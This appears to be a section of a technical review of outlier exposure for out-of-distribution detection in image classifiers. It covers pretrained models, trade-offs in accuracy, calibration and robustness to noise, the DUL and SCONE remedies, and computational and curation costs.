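### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on hundreds of millions of images already covers most kinds of everyday outlier, which could make an auxiliary set unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested two models pretrained at this scale, CLIP and DINOv2, on ImageNet-1K without any outlier training. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images. They compared both models with an ordinary ImageNet classifier that had the same vision transformer design.

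CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on far outliers, but its results on near outliers were mixed. DINOv2 was better on both, and more accurate at classification. Zhang and colleagues consider it too early to judge CLIP, because most detection scores do not work with it. They did not fine-tune either model, with or without outliers, so the comparison does not show how much an outlier pool would add to pretraining.

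A network's output probabilities don't always reflect what it learned in pretraining. Shah's leaf classifier was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cars, yet its maximum probability could not tell cars from leaves. Its features were much more useful. When Shah scored images by the distance from their features to those of the five nearest training images, AUROC on flowers rose to 81% without outliers or retraining, within two points of what outlier exposure achieved with the maximum probability. For a pretrained network, a better score may therefore provide much of the benefit of training on auxiliary images.

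Real outliers can still improve the features themselves. After Shah fine-tuned the leaf classifier with the energy margin, the same distance score reached 98% on flowers. This fits the earlier experiments with CLIP on one normal class, where a pool of outliers helped a lot on handwritten digits but hardly on CIFAR-10.

None of these comparisons tests a large pretrained model on 1,000 classes with and without a pool of real images. That experiment would show whether the method still fails on ImageNet-1K, as it did for the 2018 team. Wang and colleagues came closest when they fine-tuned CLIP with YFCC15M, but they suspect that CLIP had already learned from those images.

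## What does outlier exposure do to accuracy, calibration and robustness?

A classifier trained with outlier exposure usually recognises clean images of the known classes about as well as one trained without it, but several experiments show large losses of accuracy on noisy or blurred images. The training also changes what the classifier's confidence means, which matters to anyone who uses it as a probability.

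### Accuracy on clean images

In an ideal network the penalty would not affect accuracy, and its effect in real networks is small. Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 5.16% before fine-tuning and 5.27% after, a difference of 11 images in a test set of 10,000. A network trained from scratch with the auxiliary images had a lower error rate of 4.26%.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, who are not the group behind OpenOOD, repeated the fine-tuning with larger networks and other pools. The table shows accuracy, with the 2018 results in the first two rows:

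| Known classes | Auxiliary set | Training with outliers | Ordinary | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | Fine-tuning | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | From scratch | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | Fine-tuning | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | Fine-tuning | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Fine-tuning | 81.0% | 80.2% |
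| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | Fine-tuning | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | The other 800 classes | Fine-tuning | 85.2% | 84.9% |

The accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 are about the size of the variation between runs, but the 0.8-point loss on CIFAR-100 is several times larger. The much larger losses described earlier, such as the three points on CIFAR-10 that Yang and colleagues reported, came with pools that contained known classes.

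Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain why training from scratch reduced the error. The extra photographs may have helped the shared layers learn more general features, but training from scratch does not always help. POEM, which trains from scratch on the auxiliary images nearest the boundary, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.1% to 94.3% with ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary set, and to 95.4% with TIN-597. The OpenOOD researchers had removed classes related to CIFAR from TIN-597, whereas ImageNet-RC covers all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, including many breeds of dog. A method that selects the hardest images from ImageNet-RC will probably select those dogs as outliers, even though dog is a CIFAR-10 class.

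### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images it labels with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error measures how far a classifier is from this:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_c\big[(\text{accuracy at confidence } c \;-\; c)^2\big]}$$

To estimate calibration error, Hendrycks and colleagues divided the test images by confidence into groups of about 100 and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They also reported the average absolute gap, which gives less weight to large gaps.

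Their test mixes in-distribution images with outliers. An outlier has no correct label, so any prediction for it counts as a mistake. Before the test, they fitted a softmax temperature to each network using labelled images held out from training. This is a standard way to improve calibration, so the ordinary network in the comparison had already had some help:

| Known classes | RMS error, ordinary | RMS error, outlier exposure | Average gap, ordinary | Average gap, outlier exposure |
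|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the test mix as half in-distribution images and half outliers, but their figures fit one outlier for every five in-distribution images, the ratio in their detection tests. The SVHN classifier separates outliers from digits almost perfectly, but its confidence cannot fall below 10%, even on outliers, where every prediction counts as wrong. If half the test images were outliers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy could not be much below 5%, but the published gap is 2.4%. With one outlier in six images, the minimum is about 1.7%.

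With ten classes, a classifier's confidence cannot fall below 10%, and this minimum contributes to calibration error. Hendrycks and colleagues removed it by rescaling the confidence p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes. For models trained with outlier exposure, the rescaling lowered RMS calibration error from 9.3% to 6.7% on CIFAR-10. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, where the minimum is only 1%.

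This test rewards low confidence on outliers, and the penalty trains the network to give it. A network can therefore score much better without becoming better calibrated on the known classes. Suppose a test has 100 outliers and 500 in-distribution images, which the network labels with a confidence of 0.95 and gets right 95% of the time. If the outliers also get a confidence of 0.95, only 79% of all predictions are correct and the RMS error is about 16%. If the outliers get 0.10, the error falls to about 4%, although the predictions for the other 500 images are the same.

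Hendrycks and colleagues give no calibration error for in-distribution images alone, and outlier exposure could increase it. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a mix of in-distribution images and outliers, and gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.75. If 20 of those are outliers, all 75 correct predictions come from the other 80 images, so the classifier is right on about 94% of the in-distribution images and is underconfident on them. The prediction that minimizes the outlier exposure loss is also underconfident on in-distribution images that resemble the auxiliary outliers. Fitting a temperature to labelled in-distribution images can correct this on average, but not for each image.

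The right confidence therefore depends on the proportion of outliers among the images a classifier is given. A classifier calibrated for data in which one in six images is an outlier will be underconfident if outliers are rarer and overconfident if they are more common. Measuring the error separately on in-distribution images, before and after training with outliers, would show how much that training harms performance on the main task.

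### Known classes in altered form

A detector should give low confidence to a photograph of an unknown animal but still recognise a dog in fog. Both differ from the training images, so a network that learns to give low confidence to anything unusual may stop recognising the dog. Outlier exposure shrinks the gaps between logits on auxiliary images. If it also shrinks them on foggy dogs, the "dog" logit might exceed the "cat" logit by 1 instead of 5, and a small disturbance could then change the prediction.

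Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the test images of the known classes. They fine-tuned Wide ResNets for 20 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-18 networks for 10 epochs on ImageNet-200, with λ = 0.5. FPR95 treats in-distribution images as the positive class:

| Known classes | Auxiliary set | Noisy accuracy, ordinary | Noisy accuracy, outlier exposure | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, outlier exposure |
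|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 87.4% | 72.6% | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.4% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 56.0% | 45.5% | 74.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 56.0% | 46.3% | 74.6% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | The other 800 classes | 74.8% | 74.8% | 58.2% | 53.6% |

The CIFAR classifiers lost 7 to 15 points of accuracy on noisy images but less than one point on clean images. Known-class images in ImageNet-RC may have worsened the CIFAR-10 result, but they cannot fully explain it, because the loss was also 7 points with the cleaner TIN-597. The paper describes the noise level inconsistently, so the size of the loss is hard to compare with results from other experiments.

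The ImageNet-200 network lost no accuracy, but its detection improved little, so the penalty may have changed that network less. The pool was also designed to exclude known classes. Wang and colleagues, however, found a loss in outlier-aware accuracy when they used ImageNet classifiers and the uncleaned YFCC15M. Their measure combines recognising altered images with rejecting likely mistakes.

A second test used 15 standard kinds of corruption. These are error rates for a selection of them with CIFAR-10:

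| Corruption | Ordinary | Outlier exposure, ImageNet-RC | Outlier exposure, TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 42.4% | 82.0% | 52.0% |
| Impulse noise | 44.1% | 70.9% | 56.5% |
| Frost | 18.0% | 31.8% | 24.6% |
| JPEG compression | 18.6% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Fog | 9.6% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 18.2% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |

Most of the damage comes from corruptions that disturb fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast, which mostly preserve it, have little effect. The choice of auxiliary pool also affects which corruptions do harm, as the JPEG row shows. Possibly the auxiliary images differ from CIFAR in how they were shrunk or compressed, and the network may have learned to treat traces of that processing as signs of an outlier. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

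Lowering λ reduces the damage to accuracy on noisy images. In a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had an error of only 9.6% on noisy images and an FPR95 of 35.2%. The usual λ of 0.5 raised the error to 18.5% and cut FPR95 to 5.6%. With λ a thousand times smaller, the error was 13.6% and FPR95 was 8.4%, so the smaller weight kept about nine tenths of the improvement in detection with less than half of the increase in error.

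Zhang and colleagues argue that the conflict is built into the training objective. They prove a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss for altered images of the known classes:

$$\text{loss on altered images} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\ell_{OE} - \log K}\Big] - 2d$$

Here $\ell_{OE}$ is the uniform penalty on the test outliers, which has a minimum of log K, and C is a constant. The distance d measures how much more the predictions of two networks of the same design can differ on altered images than on outliers. As the penalty approaches its minimum, the middle term vanishes and the bound rises.

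The bound is often too weak to matter. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, C is about 0.8, so the bound is positive only if d is below 0.4. But d can be as large as 1, and a flexible network that can tell foggy dogs from teapots could come close to that. The bound also applies to the loss, which can be high even when the top class is right. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the conflict than the theorem.

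### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), represents uncertainty about outliers separately from the class probabilities. It uses the network's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. Parameters of (90, 5, 5) and (9, 0.5, 0.5) both give the first class an average probability of 90%, but the second distribution is much more spread out. DUL fine-tunes the network to increase the spread on auxiliary images while penalizing changes to their class probabilities. The detector uses the spread as its score.

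In all five combinations of known classes and pool, DUL had slightly higher accuracy on noisy images than ordinary training and a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, its noisy accuracy was 88.0% and its FPR95 was 5.9%. Some of this improvement may come from DUL's lower starting learning rate, which was 0.00005 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.001 for outlier exposure. DUL's constraint on class probabilities forbids the change that outlier exposure's uniform target requires. Adding only this constraint to outlier exposure restored noisy accuracy to 87.4% but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%.

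Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, considered a harder case, in which the unlabelled pool itself contains altered images of the known classes. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, half of the pool was noisy CIFAR-10 images, 40% was clean ones and only a tenth was outliers. (A caption in the paper gives the first and last shares the other way round, but the paper's other results match these.) The outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers, which makes detection easier:

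| Training | Noisy accuracy, SVHN as outliers | FPR95, SVHN | Noisy accuracy, Places365 as outliers | FPR95, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, energy score | 75.1% | 35.6% | 75.1% | 40.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 37.6% | 0.8% | 36.0% | 27.0% |
| WOODS | 52.8% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 30.5% |
| SCONE | 84.7% | 10.9% | 85.2% | 37.6% |

Outlier exposure halved accuracy on noisy images, which is unsurprising because it trained the model toward uniform predictions on noisy images of the same kind. The pool's effect can be seen more directly with WOODS, which had 76.4% accuracy on noisy images when the pool contained none, slightly above ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 73.7% when noisy images made up a tenth of the pool, and to 65.6% when they made up a fifth.

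SCONE, by Bai and colleagues, changes one constraint in WOODS so that the energy of labelled images is kept below a negative margin, such as −10, rather than below zero. Noisy images lie close to clean images of the same class in feature space, so pushing the clean ones far below the threshold should pull the noisy ones below it too. With SVHN as the outliers, accuracy on noisy images rose from 52.8% with no margin to 58.5% with a margin of −2 and 84.7% with −10. Moving the margin further below zero did not improve accuracy further and nearly doubled FPR95.

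Bai and colleagues choose the margin without labels, by tracking what share of a mixed validation set the detector rejects. That share fell from 56% to 17% as the margin went from −2 to −10, a sign that the detector had stopped rejecting most of the noisy images.

SCONE depends on having the right altered images in its pool. When the pool had no noisy images, SCONE's accuracy on noisy images was 76.5%, hardly better than that of WOODS. When Zhang and colleagues ran SCONE on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC and no noisy images, its accuracy on noisy test images was 78.8%, well below the 87.4% for ordinary training. DUL needs no altered images, but SCONE can learn from them when a deployed classifier collects them anyway.

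### Cost

The penalty takes little computation, but every auxiliary image has to pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues used 128 labelled and 256 auxiliary images per step, three times as many images as in ordinary training, so each step takes roughly three times the computation. With those proportions, the 2018 recipe of 100 ordinary epochs and ten of fine-tuning takes about 30% more computation than ordinary training. Training from scratch with outliers for 100 epochs would take about three times as much as ordinary training.

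On a single graphics card, Zhang and colleagues measured epoch times for outlier exposure ranging from 121 to 1,108 seconds on the CIFAR datasets, although the network and batch sizes were the same. Loading the images or other work on the machine probably caused much of the difference, so these timings are a poor guide to which method needs less computation.

All of 80 Million Tiny Images takes about 244 gigabytes of storage, but the 300,000-image subset takes less than one. A million photographs at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 150 gigabytes uncompressed.

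Checking a pool can take far more work than storing it. At one image per second, a person would need about 83 hours to check the 300,000-image subset once, and more than 22,000 hours for the full collection. Someone also has to repeat the check when the known classes change. If a classifier gains a "teapot" class, for example, every teapot image in its pool becomes contamination instead of a useful outlier.
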